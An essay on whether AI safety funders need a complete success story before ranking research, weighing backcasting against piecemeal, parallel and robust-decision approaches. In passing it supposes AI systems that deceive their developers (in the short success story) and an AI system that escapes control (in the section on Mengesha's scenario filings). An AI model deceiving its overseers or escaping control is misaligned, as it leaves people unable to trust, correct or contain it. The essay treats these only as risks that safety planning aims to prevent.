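# Backcasting from a Successful AI Transition: Must a Full Success Story Come Before Research Priorities?

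## What planning research backwards from success means

Backcasting is planning that starts from a desired future and works backwards to the steps it requires. Some people in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, use it to choose research. They describe how the arrival of very powerful AI could go well, find the parts that nobody yet knows how to bring about, and put their time and money into those. Others prefer to back several kinds of work that each look useful on their own, then do more of whatever succeeds.

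The disagreement matters most to someone who has to choose between projects. Suppose a funder has ten proposals for AI safety projects and money for three. One team wants to build cheaper tools for monitoring what AI systems do, another wants to work out how inspectors could verify a treaty on AI, and a third wants to help AI companies protect their models from thieves. All ten teams are competent, and their topics all sound relevant. The funder could start scoring the proposals right away, or could first write down how the AI transition is supposed to go well and see which proposals that would require. A researcher who has ten ideas and can't pursue them all faces much the same choice.

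### Forecasting, scenario planning and backcasting

A household hopes to buy a home in five years. It can forecast that if it keeps saving $600 a month, it will have $36,000 by then. It can use scenario planning to check how its savings would hold up if one of the earners lost a job, interest rates rose, or a baby arrived. Or it can backcast, starting from the $60,000 deposit it will need and calculating that it must save $1,000 a month for the next sixty months. Backcasting turns the household's hope into a specific problem, which is how to find another $400 a month.

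*Scenario Types and Techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts studies of the future by the question the user needs answered: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a particular target. The household asked all three in turn. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) explains in *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) that forecasting is weak over long periods because most forecasting models project past trends forward and assume the system will keep working the same way. The models become less reliable as the system changes. Someone planning for very powerful AI expects that kind of change.

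The Cynefin Co traces backcasting to energy and sustainability policy. In GO-Science's version, a group of eight to sixteen people starts with a preferred future and lists how it differs from the present. They build a timeline from that future back to today, asking at each event what had to happen before it. They then mark each critical event as wholly, partly or not at all within their control, decide what to do about the ones they control and how to influence the rest, and write an action plan. The exercise takes four or five hours over two workshops.

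Those workshops produce a list of actions, and participants presumably know how to carry out many of them once they see the need. Choosing research is a less obvious use of backcasting. GO-Science's recommended route for finding gaps in knowledge and shaping a research agenda uses expert surveys, interviews and several ways of spotting and mapping early signs of change, but not backcasting.

### Success stories and where they end

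The AI transition is the period in which AI goes from today's systems to ones that outperform people at nearly all work. A success story is an account of how that transition goes well, naming the steps and who takes them. In a very short one, AI companies learn to tell when a system is deceiving them and use the systems they can trust to speed up safety research. Every developer then adopts the results, and governments stop anyone who refuses. A person or group's mainline is the one story they plan around. A gap is a step that a success story needs but that nobody yet knows how to carry out. In the example above, the first and last steps, detecting deception and stopping developers who refuse, are probably gaps.

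Many safety projects concern alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. A success story about alignment alone would leave a lot out, but people disagree about how much a good outcome has to include. *Effective Altruism in the Age of AGI*, an essay about life after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), adds the welfare of AI systems, the concentration of power and the governance of space. In *AI Governance Needs a Theory of Victory*, Katzke and Bullock (2024) aim only for "existential security", a state in which the risk of a permanent catastrophe from AI stays negligible for a very long time. They leave it to people in that world to decide what a flourishing future looks like.

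The choice of ending affects the funder before anyone has written the steps leading to it. A proposal on the welfare of AI systems could be central to a story with the wider ending but irrelevant to one that stops at security.

### Three strengths of the completeness requirement

Under the completeness requirement, people must specify a success story from start to finish before they prioritize research. The requirement has at least three versions, which differ in strength and would require quite different things of the funder.

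- (a) Full story first: nobody ranks any project until the story is fully specified. The funder puts the ten proposals in a drawer and works on the story.
- (b) Rough story first: the funder sketches the whole path from today to the end, ranks the proposals against the sketch, and fills in details later.
- (c) One story per project: each team explains how its own work would lead to a good outcome, and the explanations need not fit together.

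Strength (a) is hard to find in print. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* (Direct Institutional Plan) probably comes nearest. ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and argues that an effective plan addresses "the entire problem end-to-end". Its example of failing to do this is METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous behavior. In ControlAI's account, METR develops and improves tests, one day catches something alarming, and tells a company or a government in the hope that it will act, but nothing obliges anyone to. ControlAI argues that if every organization plans like this, each will assume that somebody else will do the hardest part, and it won't get done.

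That is a strong demand on plans, but ControlAI does not say that all ranking of research must wait until such a plan exists. METR could also reply that an organization can sensibly do one step of a plan as long as somebody has the whole plan in view, though it would be worrying if nobody in the field did.

Marius Hobbhahn's *What's the Short Timeline Plan?* (January 2025) fits (b), with a strong wish for more detail soon. Hobbhahn, of the safety organization Apollo Research, thought it plausible that AI would be able to replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027, and wrote that "acting without a clear plan is irresponsible". Hobbhahn asks AI companies to publish detailed plans so that governments, academics and civil society can criticize them. This can easily sound like support for (a), but Hobbhahn ranks work without having a complete plan. Hobbhahn presents the post's list of measures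 as a best guess at the minimum and admits that some of the post's assumptions clash, but still sorts the measures into a layer that any plan must contain and a layer that matters somewhat less.

Sam Bowman's essay *The Checklist* is an example of (b). It tells a rough story in chapters, starting with the present, and Bowman expects later chapters to motivate much of the work in the first.

Katzke and Bullock's position is harder to classify. They ask for a theory of victory, a desired end state together with a strategy that could plausibly reach it. The strategy has to prescribe action, so "we get lucky" does not count, and it has to be believable, which rules out persuading every major AI company to voluntarily stop at once. They would judge each project by which theories of victory it supports, which resembles (b). But they describe three such theories without choosing one. Where no theory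 is clearly best, they lean towards work that supports several, so a funder could follow their advice without having a mainline.

The clearest statement of (c) is *Have an Unreasonably Specific Story about the Future*, a post about connecting daily work to distant goals. It asks for at least one concrete chain of events from the work to the goal. For research on cheaper monitoring, the chain starts from the hope of getting useful work out of AI systems that are not yet superintelligent. Good monitoring lets people use more capable systems before the danger becomes too great, but only if AI companies adopt it, which they are more likely to do if it costs less. The researcher therefore needs either a job at such a company or a way to get its attention. The post uses the chain to test the work rather than to forecast, and concedes that events will hardly ever follow it exactly, because every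 added detail makes a story less probable.

The test is weak, as the post makes clear. Talking to friends and family about the risk of extinction passes it, because they are members of the public, politicians listen to the public, and international agreement needs politicians. Passing shows that the conversation could help, but not that it is the best use of the time. This is a serious limitation for the funder, since (c) might eliminate two proposals out of ten and leave the other eight unranked.

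Holden Karnofsky, who used to lead Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, rejects the search for one plan. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* offers "a set of plays, each of which might be useful". Karnofsky favors work where a little success helps a little, a lot of success helps a lot, and the work helps even if other people neglect their parts. People can try several plays and do more of what works. Karnofsky still sketches what success might look like, but says in an interview, *Holden Karnofsky's Four Part Playbook for Dealing with AI*, that much of the case for telling such stories in advance depends on the possibility that AI moves a lot faster than anyone expects. If it moves slowly, people can respond to problems as they appear.

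### What "complete" could mean

Even someone who accepts (a) has to say when a story is finished. There are four plausible answers, and BlueDot's *What Makes a Good AI Safety Plan* contains a version of each. BlueDot runs AI safety courses, and this checklist is for people who want to write a plan for the whole field.

A story could be complete when it names every step. BlueDot wants a plan to cover all the actions needed, in every country and until the world is safe. GO-Science similarly tells planners to include events they don't control. Naming steps takes fairly little effort, and it is enough to expose a plan that ends when someone receives a worrying test result.

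A story could instead be complete when someone is responsible for every step. BlueDot asks who does what, when, how and why, and the "why" includes the responsible party's own motives. The short success story fails this test because it relies on governments to stop anyone who refuses, but doesn't specify which governments or what would make them willing.

Showing that every step is feasible is more demanding. BlueDot settles for "reasonably plausible", and generally excludes plans in which important actors work against their own interests. Requiring proof would make (a) circular. For example, whether companies can learn to detect deception by an AI system is a research question, so the funder would have to pay for that research to finish the story that is supposed to help decide whether to fund it.

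The last possibility is a story that covers every contingency. Katzke and Bullock come close to asking for this when they write that a robust theory of victory is probably a set of conditionals, with different strategies for different ways the world could turn out. BlueDot lists robustness as a nice-to-have, perhaps because there are so many contingencies to cover. Its notes on building a plan name six uncertain features of the future, including how soon transformative AI arrives, how suddenly its abilities jump and how well countries cooperate. If each could take only two values, there would be 64 combinations, and a fully robust story would need an answer for all of them.

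So (a) might take the funder a few weeks or might never end, depending on which kind of completeness the funder has in mind. In BlueDot's notes, someone who spent more than a hundred hours on AI safety strategy in one month advises setting a deadline and keeping to it, because every approach described there could otherwise go on indefinitely.

### Two rival predictions

Supporters of success stories expect a concrete story to expose gaps. According to BlueDot's notes, vague plans are useless and immune to criticism, while specific plans get attacked and then improve. In the monitoring example, a critic could read the written chain and question one link, such as whether AI companies really pay attention to outside research. This does not always work so well. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who found AI 2040: Plan A,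 a detailed success story, so implausible that he was not sure where to start.

People can also look for gaps by imagining failure. In a premortem, planners assume that their plan has failed and explain why. *Defusing AGI Danger* recommends a similar exercise that doesn't start from a plan: telling a specific story of how AI causes a disaster, then breaking one of its assumptions. Breaking one assumption is enough to stop that disaster, whereas a success story needs all its assumptions to hold. But there are a great many disaster stories. When BlueDot tried a systematic version, about five major risks grew into some 25 scenarios, 125 steps and potentially thousands of countermeasures, many of which conflicted with one another. BlueDot then tried a short series of milestones on the way to success and found that they gave a clearer sense of direction, although they did not stay in order.

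The rival prediction is that a concrete story narrows the search. In its guide to backcasting, New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) warns that the method "doesn't support divergent or creative thinking" and that people can be too optimistic even when they work backwards. It tells planners to explore a range of possible futures in a separate exercise first. Psychologists and design researchers call two of the possible problems anchoring and fixation. Anchoring occurs when a starting figure or idea pulls later judgments towards it, and a first plan may have the same effect. Fixation means reproducing features of a previous example, including its flaws, when designing something new. A funder who has read one vivid story about AI companies using AI to do safety research may keep finding similar proposals more relevant, and may not notice that the story has no treaty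 because its author never considered one.

BlueDot and DPMC report lessons from practice or pass on advice. Neither compares people who wrote a success story with people who did not. To test the first prediction, a proper comparison would have to count how many real missing steps people find. To test the second, it would have to count separately how many different kinds of solution they go on to consider.

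The predictions are compatible because both numbers could change at once. By working backwards from a $60,000 deposit, the household learned that it was $400 a month short, which is useful to know. But it may now spend five years looking for that $400 a month and never consider whether it could buy in a cheaper town.

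## How a success story ranks research, and how complete it must be

A funder can turn a success story into a ranking of proposals by assigning a rough probability to each step in the story and calculating the ranking from those probabilities. The same arithmetic shows how much harm an incomplete story does.

### The weakest step comes first

Take an invented story with four steps. Researchers build a reliable test for dangerous AI systems (probability 0.9), AI companies agree to use it (0.8), their governments make it compulsory (0.5), and rival countries sign a treaty that does the same (0.2). Suppose the steps are independent, which means that success or failure at one has no effect on the chances of the others. The story only comes true if all four work, so its probability P is the product of the step probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

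P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.072

Suppose a project raises one step's probability from pᵢ to pᵢ + d. The other factors stay the same, and their product is P/pᵢ, so the project adds d × P/pᵢ to the chance of overall success. This gain is larger when pᵢ is smaller, so if ten percentage points cost the same at every step, the funder should start with the least likely step. Ten points on the treaty add 0.036 to P, while ten points on the test add only 0.008, because a better test doesn't help when the treaty fails, which is most of the time.

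This story leaves out verification. A treaty is of little use unless inspectors can tell whether a country is cheating. If the chance that they can is 0.1, P falls to 0.0072, and the gains change as follows.

| Step | Probability | Gain from ten points, four-step story | Gain from ten points, five-step story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable test | 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.0008 |
| Companies agree | 0.8 | 0.009 | 0.0009 |
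| Governments require it | 0.5 | 0.0144 | 0.00144 |
| Treaty | 0.2 | 0.036 | 0.0036 |
| Inspection | 0.1 | not in the story | 0.0072 |

Inspection is now the top priority and worth twice as much as the treaty. A funder with the four-step story would have seen no reason to back the team that wants to work out how inspectors could verify a treaty. But the treaty is still worth 4.5 times as much as the test, because the forgotten step multiplies the value of all the other work by 0.1. Under these assumptions, omitting a step hides the work on that step but doesn't change how the other work ranks.

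This is encouraging for anyone who wants to start from a rough story, though omissions still do damage. The funder misses the best project and believes everything else in the story is worth ten times its real value. That overestimate would matter if some of the money could go to preventing pandemics instead.

### Costs, side effects and alternatives

Raising a step's probability by ten points will rarely cost the same at every step. If it costs five times as much for the treaty as for the test, the test becomes the better buy. The funder therefore has to rank projects by gain per dollar, which is d × P/pᵢ divided by the cost. A step can be weak because few people have worked on it or because it is close to impossible, and the funder can't tell which from the probability alone.

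P is still a product when the steps depend on one another, as long as each probability is the chance that a step works given that the earlier ones did. The rule fails when a project aimed at one step changes the chances of another. Suppose a project raises the test's probability from 0.9 to 1 and also makes the test portable enough for inspectors to use, which raises inspection from 0.1 to 0.15. P then rises from 0.0072 to 0.012, a gain of 0.0048. Raising the treaty's probability by ten percentage points still adds 0.0036. The test project now ranks above the treaty, and a funder who overlooked its effect on inspection would put them in the wrong order.

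A forgotten alternative can also reverse the order. Suppose again that inspection is left out, but that the countries that make advanced chips could refuse to sell them to any developer who skips the test. Suppose also that this has a 0.7 chance of working, independently of the treaty, and that either one is enough. The fourth step then fails only if both fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.76. Ten points on the treaty now add only about 0.011 to P, because the chip controls would usually be enough without it. Ten points on the test add about 0.030, and ten points on the chip controls add 0.029. So when two pieces of work are different ways to do the same thing, the funder should improve the stronger one, which is the opposite of the rule for successive steps.

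People who write success stories probably tend to make this second kind of omission, since a story normally follows one route. If so, naming every step matters less for ranking than it seems to, and asking what could replace each step matters more.

### A ranking that holds only inside the mainline

All of this assumed that the funder has the right story. Suppose the mainline has the leading countries cooperating on AI, which has a 0.3 chance of happening. Project X, a joint inspection center, adds ten percentage points to the chance of a good outcome if they cooperate and nothing if they don't. Project Y, which protects AI models from theft, adds five points either way. Within the mainline, X is the better choice. Across all possible futures, X adds an average of only 0.3 × 10 = 3 points, while Y adds 5, so Y is better. X would be the better choice overall only if the chance of cooperation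 were above 0.5.

A detailed mainline makes this mistake easier. If the 64 combinations of BlueDot's six uncertain features are all equally likely, a story that specifies every feature describes one future in 64. A project that would help only in that exact future would hardly ever be worth funding. But most projects aren't that fragile, and one that depends on only two of the features would work in 16 of the 64 futures. Writing down the other four does no harm unless the funder treats them as facts when scoring proposals. A funder could avoid most of the problem by asking which features of the story each proposal depends on and how likely they are.

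### When it is cheaper to search backwards

The ranking rule applies to any list of steps, whether its author worked forwards or backwards. Working backwards can save a lot of effort. Suppose a planner faces three options at each of five stages, and only one sequence of choices leads to the goal. Working forwards, the planner may have to examine 3⁵ = 243 sequences. If each point on the way can be reached from only one earlier point, working backwards takes five steps. Similarly, a paper maze with many dead ends near the entrance may have only one path leading back from the exit.

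Sharp and Eldar's *Humans adaptively deploy forward and backward prediction* (2024) turned the idea into a model and tested it on people. The model predicts forward using a successor representation, which records what tends to follow each present event, and backward using a predecessor representation, which records what tends to come before each later event. Backward prediction is more efficient when possible future events outnumber possible present ones (a "divergent" environment), and forward prediction is more efficient when present events outnumber future ones (a "convergent" environment).

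*Why people predict backward or forward* reports six preregistered experiments with 1,299 people. Participants spent many trials learning how likely some emojis were to lead to others. The experimenters then told them which emojis would earn large rewards and asked them to choose the actions most likely to lead there, without any feedback. Participants predicted backwards in divergent environments and forwards in convergent ones, including in tasks that took two actions to reach the goal.

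To tell whether participants were predicting forward or backward, the experimenters varied how often they started from particular emojis, which distorts backward prediction but not forward prediction. Suppose ten teams try method A and five succeed, while a hundred teams try method B and twenty succeed. Someone who looks back from the 25 successes finds that B came before 80% of them, even though A works half the time and B only one time in five. A funder who works backward from past successes could easily favor whatever most people were already doing.

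It is hard to say whether the AI transition is divergent or convergent, and the answer probably depends on the ending the planner chooses. Many routes could lead to a broad ending like existential security, so searching backward from it also branches quickly. A treaty with working inspections has fewer possible predecessors, but it could be the wrong ending to plan for. Participants in the experiments also knew their small world well before they planned in it. Nobody has seen an AI transition, so a planner has to guess how one step leads to another, whether working forward or backward.

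### Lindblom and Popper on doing without a blueprint

The best-known attack on planning everything first is *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959), by the political scientist Charles Lindblom. He imagines an official who has to deal with inflation. The official could list every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and work out how much of each is worth trading for the others. He would then list every possible policy, including abolishing markets and removing all public controls, and compare them all systematically. Or he could aim to keep prices level, bear in mind a few other goals such as full employment, and ignore most of the rest. Lindblom calls this second method successive limited comparisons. The official chooses among a few options, sees what happens, and chooses again.

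Lindblom's argument has three main premises, and they do unequal damage to the completeness requirement.

The first objection is that Lindblom thinks a comprehensive comparison is possible only for very simple problems. This is a serious objection to a story that covers every contingency, but describing one believable path from start to finish doesn't require a survey of all the paths.

Lindblom also doubts that people can settle their goals before they look at their options. The University of Utah's summary, *Muddling Through*, describes choosing values and analyzing the action needed as "closely intertwined". A government may not know how much unemployment it would accept for stable prices until it compares two actual policies. Aiming only for existential security, as Katzke and Bullock do, avoids just part of this problem. People will still disagree about how much surveillance or delay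 they would accept for security, and many won't know until somebody proposes a particular treaty.

The third premise is that people can correct small mistakes as they go. If prices rise too fast this year, the official can try something else next year. A supporter of full planning can reply that some mistakes with very powerful AI might not allow a second attempt. This is a good reply when deciding whether to release a dangerous system, but a much weaker one when deciding which research to fund. A funder who backs the wrong monitoring team can usually switch to another after losing a year and some money.

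Karl Popper had made a related case in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), against what he called utopian engineering. The utopian engineer fixes an ideal society first and treats every practical step as a means to it. Popper preferred piecemeal engineering, which goes after the most urgent evils one at a time. He argued that people agree more readily on evils such as hunger than on an ideal, and that they learn from reforms only when these are small enough for them to see which change caused which result.

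Popper was worried about people who carry out blueprints, and a funder who writes a success story hasn't carried one out. The funder can write the whole story, fund one small project from it, and discard the story if the project fails. Popper's point about learning applies more to what the funder does after writing the story. If the funder picks ten projects that only make sense together and the plan stalls, it will be hard to find out which project was the mistake.

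Starting with urgent evils also has a weakness when the worst evil has not happened yet. Everyone could see hunger, but to decide which future danger is urgent, a funder needs some account of how events will unfold. A piecemeal approach to AI may therefore still need a fairly detailed story.

### Objectives that mislead a search

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley go further than Lindblom or Popper. They argue that aiming at a goal can prevent people from reaching it. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart looks like progress but tightens the trap, and a person has to push them together first to get free.

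Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested the idea with simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, and an evolutionary algorithm kept the best networks and varied them. In one condition, the best networks were those whose robots finished closest to the goal. In the other, called novelty search, the best were those whose robots finished far from where earlier robots had ended up, regardless of how close they were to the goal. The algorithm and its settings were otherwise identical.

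Both mazes had dead ends near the goal. In the easier one, both methods found a solution in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed an average of 18,274 trials and goal-driven search needed 56,334. In the harder maze, a robot had to move well away from the goal before it could reach it. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs and goal-driven search in 3. Choosing networks at random solved it in 4 runs, so knowing the distance to the goal did not help there.

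The argument from robots to research is that an ambitious goal lets people measure progress by how much their work resembles the goal, but the steps that lead there often do not resemble it. People who fund whatever looks most like the goal will therefore end up in a dead end. Woolley (2012), in a dissertation that Stanley supervised, makes the claim about steps for computer-generated images, whose intermediate stages often looked nothing like the final picture.

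Backcasting avoids part of this problem. The goal-driven robots had a distance score but no map, while a person who traces the maze back from the exit isn't misled by a dead end near it. In principle, a success story is an attempt at such a map, because its author asks what must come before the goal rather than what resembles it. But this works only if the author knows what comes before what. Lehman and Stanley point out that other researchers avoid dead ends by training their programs on a sequence of graded tasks, but that this takes close knowledge of the problem, and that for ambitious goals the right sequence may be impossible to work out in advance. An author who doesn't know the sequence will probably fill the gaps with steps that resemble success.

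Novelty search can also fail. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the harder maze, the robots could wander into empty space, where they could easily reach new places without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and goal-driven search in 2. Research on AI is more like the open maze, because there is no limit to the number of new and useless projects. The robots could also fail tens of thousands of times using almost no resources. And novelty search still compares every robot with the goal to determine when to stop, so someone must at least be able to recognize success. For the funder, the experiment is mainly a reason to reserve some money for promising work that doesn't fit the success story.

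### Paying for several approaches at once

Economists who studied weapons development reached a more moderate conclusion. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), Richard Nelson of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, argued that starting several competing projects and choosing among them later can be efficient. This makes the most sense when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

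*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes through an example that Nelson published in 1961, in which the Air Force wants a new fighter plane. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 0.4 chance of being a good design, which then needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a 0.6 chance of being a poor one, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million. With two, the chance that both are poor is only 0.36, so the expected cost falls to 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = $88 million. The plane also arrives about seven months sooner on average, so the second prototype saves both time and money even though the Air Force will probably discard it.

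| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

The last row is Scherer's reply to Nelson, who had left out the option of building one prototype, testing it, and starting another only if the first is poor. This strategy is the cheapest but also the slowest. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three at once is best, as Nelson found. In general, Scherer shows that supporting more approaches makes sense when success is worth more and when each approach is less likely to work. Someone who expects very powerful AI soon, and thinks a great deal depends on it, has reason to prefer the parallel strategy.

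In *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (1962), Burton Klein, also of RAND, provides evidence that development is this uncertain. Of the planes from six fighter programs, four ended up with different engines from the ones their designers had chosen, three had different electronics, and three were used for quite different jobs. Only one kept both its planned technology and its planned role. Among 24 weapon systems, just three kept their first engine. Klein also found that early cost estimates were more scattered for projects meant to achieve a bigger advance. This is a problem for the ranking rule, which needs estimates of cost and probability at the beginning, when they are least reliable.

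Nearly all the outstanding programs in RAND's studies began with a "very loose definition" of the system. Their developers tested rudimentary hardware early and tried several approaches to hard problems. The evidence is about fifty case studies, which Klein acknowledges are not a statistical sample. People may also remember a successful program as more flexible than it was. Still, Klein's contrast with bridge building seems right. Engineers can specify a bridge completely in advance because they already know nearly everything they need to, whereas the developers of a fighter have to find out what is possible while they build it.

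Klein's argument supports a loose start only if developers can learn a lot before they have spent most of the money. Jet engine developers learned much more from a preliminary model costing $5 million to $15 million than from a design study, though serious problems could still turn up after they had spent $150 million. If nobody can learn anything until the whole project is finished, Klein says, the decision maker may as well act on the first estimates. Much of the disagreement about AI plans is about whether this condition holds for AI. People who think that experiments on today's systems reveal how to control later ones can start with a loose plan. People who think that the decisive problems will appear only in systems too powerful to experiment on have more reason to work out the whole story now, although their story will also contain more guesses.

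A success story with a clear goal and a clear gap can still support parallel projects to fill that gap. Nelson's two prototypes are both attempts at the same fighter. In 1942, the US authorities knew that an atomic bomb needed fissionable material but did not know how best to produce it. They wisely backed five methods, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four into production. According to Scherer, the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943, and one of the two favorites of December 1941 had lost its production plant by November 1942.

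A funder can use the same approach on a weak step. Five attempts that each have a 20% chance of working give a 67% chance that at least one works, but only if the attempts are independent. The funder must also be able to afford to run them at the same time. RAND's later study *Exploring Parallel Development in the Context of Agile Acquisition* warns that the approach does not suit every program and that planners need a good understanding of the technical risks before they use it.

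### Choosing actions that hold up in many futures

Robust decision making is the main alternative to planning around a single story, and it is meant for people who, unlike Nelson's Air Force, don't know the odds. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed it at RAND for problems that extend over decades, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They define deep uncertainty as not knowing, or being unable to agree on, how the system works, how likely different developments are, or how to value the outcomes. All three kinds of uncertainty apply to the AI transition.

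They would object to a success story because they hold that any single story about the future, or any small number of them, is bound to be wrong, and that a policy designed for the best guess may fail when something else happens. Their method has four elements. Analysts consider a very large number of scenarios, from hundreds to millions. They look for strategies that do reasonably well in most scenarios instead of the one that does best in the most likely scenario. They let the strategy change as information comes in. And they use a computer interactively to search for futures in which the current favorite strategy fails.

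To set up the analysis, they sort everything into four groups:

- the actions that decision makers could take soon;
- the uncertainties outside their control;
- the measures by which people will judge the results;
- the relationships that connect the other three.

For the funder, the actions would be the ten proposals, and the uncertainties would include whether countries cooperate and how quickly AI improves.

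Lempert and colleagues tried this on sustainable development over the twenty-first century, with a group of RAND experts standing in for people with different views. They began with fixed policies and found none that did well across the whole range of futures. They then tried strategies that set environmental milestones and adjust policy to meet them, but one did badly in futures where meeting the milestones cost too much. They settled on a strategy that sets ten-year milestones and adjusts policy every year to reach them, but relaxes the milestones if the cost gets too high. It did well compared with the alternatives over a wide range of futures and under four different ways of valuing the outcome. Finally, they asked the experts to invent surprises, added those to the model, and described the few futures in which the strategy would still fail. They offered the study as a demonstration of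 the method rather than as policy advice, so it can't show that anyone who used the method made better decisions.

Without probabilities, robustness can't settle the choice between the two projects in the mainline example. A funder who chooses Y does five points worse than with X if countries cooperate, and one who chooses X does five points worse than with Y if they don't, so the worst disappointment is the same either way. But the analysis reduces what people have to agree on. They need to agree only on whether the chance of cooperation is above or below 0.5, not that it is 0.3, and they may be able to do that even if their estimates range from 0.1 to 0.4.

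A funder probably won't have a computer model of the AI transition, and there are too many scenarios to assess by hand. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, gives examples of how quickly the number grows. A study of EU competition law used five variables and got 486 combinations, so it examined each variable separately. That misses interactions between variables. For instance, a fast arrival of advanced AI looks bad on its own but might be welcome if making it safe turns out to be easy. Another study used 14 variables and got 15,116,544 combinations. It used expert forecasts to reduce them to four scenarios, so it still relied partly on prediction, which scenario planning was supposed to avoid.

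Governments and think tanks mostly use a handful of scenarios. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has five, based on six uncertainties that include AI capability, security and global cooperation. For the original 2023 set, GO-Science started with 32 combinations, removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and had experts vote for the final five. GO-Science gives no probabilities and leaves out any new UK government action, so that officials can test their own policies against each future. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* also has five scenarios, each with two endings, based mainly on whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several control it.

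A funder could check ten proposals against either set in an afternoon and see which help in only one of the five futures. This would catch the mistake with X and Y. It would be much less useful for noticing that the inspectors are missing, since neither set is a plan and a scenario without a treaty has no role for them. Larger sets don't necessarily help, because a computer that varies the steps in its model a million times will not add a step the modelers forgot.

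RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* says robust decision making now combines several methods, one of which, assumption-based planning, does start from a particular plan. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a different way to combine plans with many futures. Mengesha argues that planning on a forecast leads to gridlock when people disagree about the forecast and to overconfidence when they agree. Instead, a public authority would keep a library of scenarios. For each scenario, AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file what they would do, what would trigger that response and what resources they would commit. The authority would then compare the filings to find gaps and overlaps.

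Together, these filings would form a kind of success story, with each part written by the people who have to carry it out. If every company's planned response to an escaped AI system began with a call to a government agency that had filed no response of its own, the authority would notice. Nobody has tried this yet, and companies have a reason to keep their filings vague, since a precise promise limits what they can do later. Mengesha suggests that companies post bonds and lose the money if they don't act when their own triggers are met.

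## Experiments on imagining that a plan has failed or succeeded

A premortem, in which people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why, is easier to arrange than Mengesha's scheme, which would need a new public authority and the cooperation of many companies. It requires only a plan, a few people who know it well, and an hour or two. Psychologists have also compared premortems with imagining success, so their experiments give some idea of what happens when people write a success story without asking how the plan could fail.

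### Klein's procedure

The psychologist Gary Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes the method for project teams. (Burton Klein, who studied fighter planes at RAND, is a different person.) It has five steps:

1. The team hears the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone writes down alone every reason they can think of, especially reasons they would normally be too polite to mention.
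4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason, and they keep going around until the list is complete.
5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

In a premortem, team members imagine that their plan has already failed and explain what went wrong, rather than considering what might go wrong as they would in an ordinary critique. Klein thinks that projects often fail because people with doubts keep quiet during planning, and that the exercise makes it safe for them to speak. In one session on software for planning air campaigns, a team member who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that a program would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention.

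A funder could try this on the earlier four-step story, which ended with a treaty on AI testing but included no inspectors. If the leader tells the team that it is 2035 and the treaty has collapsed, someone may well write that one country cheated and nobody could prove it. The team would then see that the story was missing a step for inspections.

### Where the 30 percent comes from

Descriptions of the premortem often quantify its benefit. Klein, for example, writes that people become 30% better at "correctly" identifying the reasons for future outcomes when they imagine that the event has already happened. He credits research published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington.

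Mitchell and colleagues found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might happen. Collins points out in *The premortem*, a short review of the evidence, that the experiment counted reasons without assessing how good they were. Someone who listed thirteen reasons instead of ten would score 30% higher, even if the three extra reasons were wrong.

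People have made stronger claims about the 30% figure as they have repeated it. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a health study, describes it as a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes. A gain that large would make a few minutes of imagination one of the best forecasting methods ever found. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems on US national security strategies, more carefully say only that people generally find it easier to think of plausible reasons for an event once they imagine that it has happened.

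Asking people to imagine that an event has already happened both places it in the past and makes it certain. To separate these two changes, an experiment needs one group that is told the plan will definitely fail next year and another that is told the year is over but the result is unknown. Collins attributes the instruction's effect to certainty, and Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, who ran a later experiment, list certainty among their explanations. If certainty is the cause, asking the funder "This plan fails. Why?" should work about as well as asking them to picture 2035 in detail.

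It would also mean that the 1989 result applies to events in general, not just failures, which is how both Klein and Collins describe it. Someone who writes a success story also treats the outcome as certain, and the reasons for a success are roughly the steps it needed. So the finding that people cite for premortems may support backcasting just as much, though in both cases a longer list is not necessarily a better one.

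### Lower confidence

Later experiments measured several effects, and a good result on one does not establish the others. A premortem could make people less confident, give them more reasons for failure, give them better reasons, or lead to a better result when they carry out the plan. The evidence is strongest that it makes people less confident.

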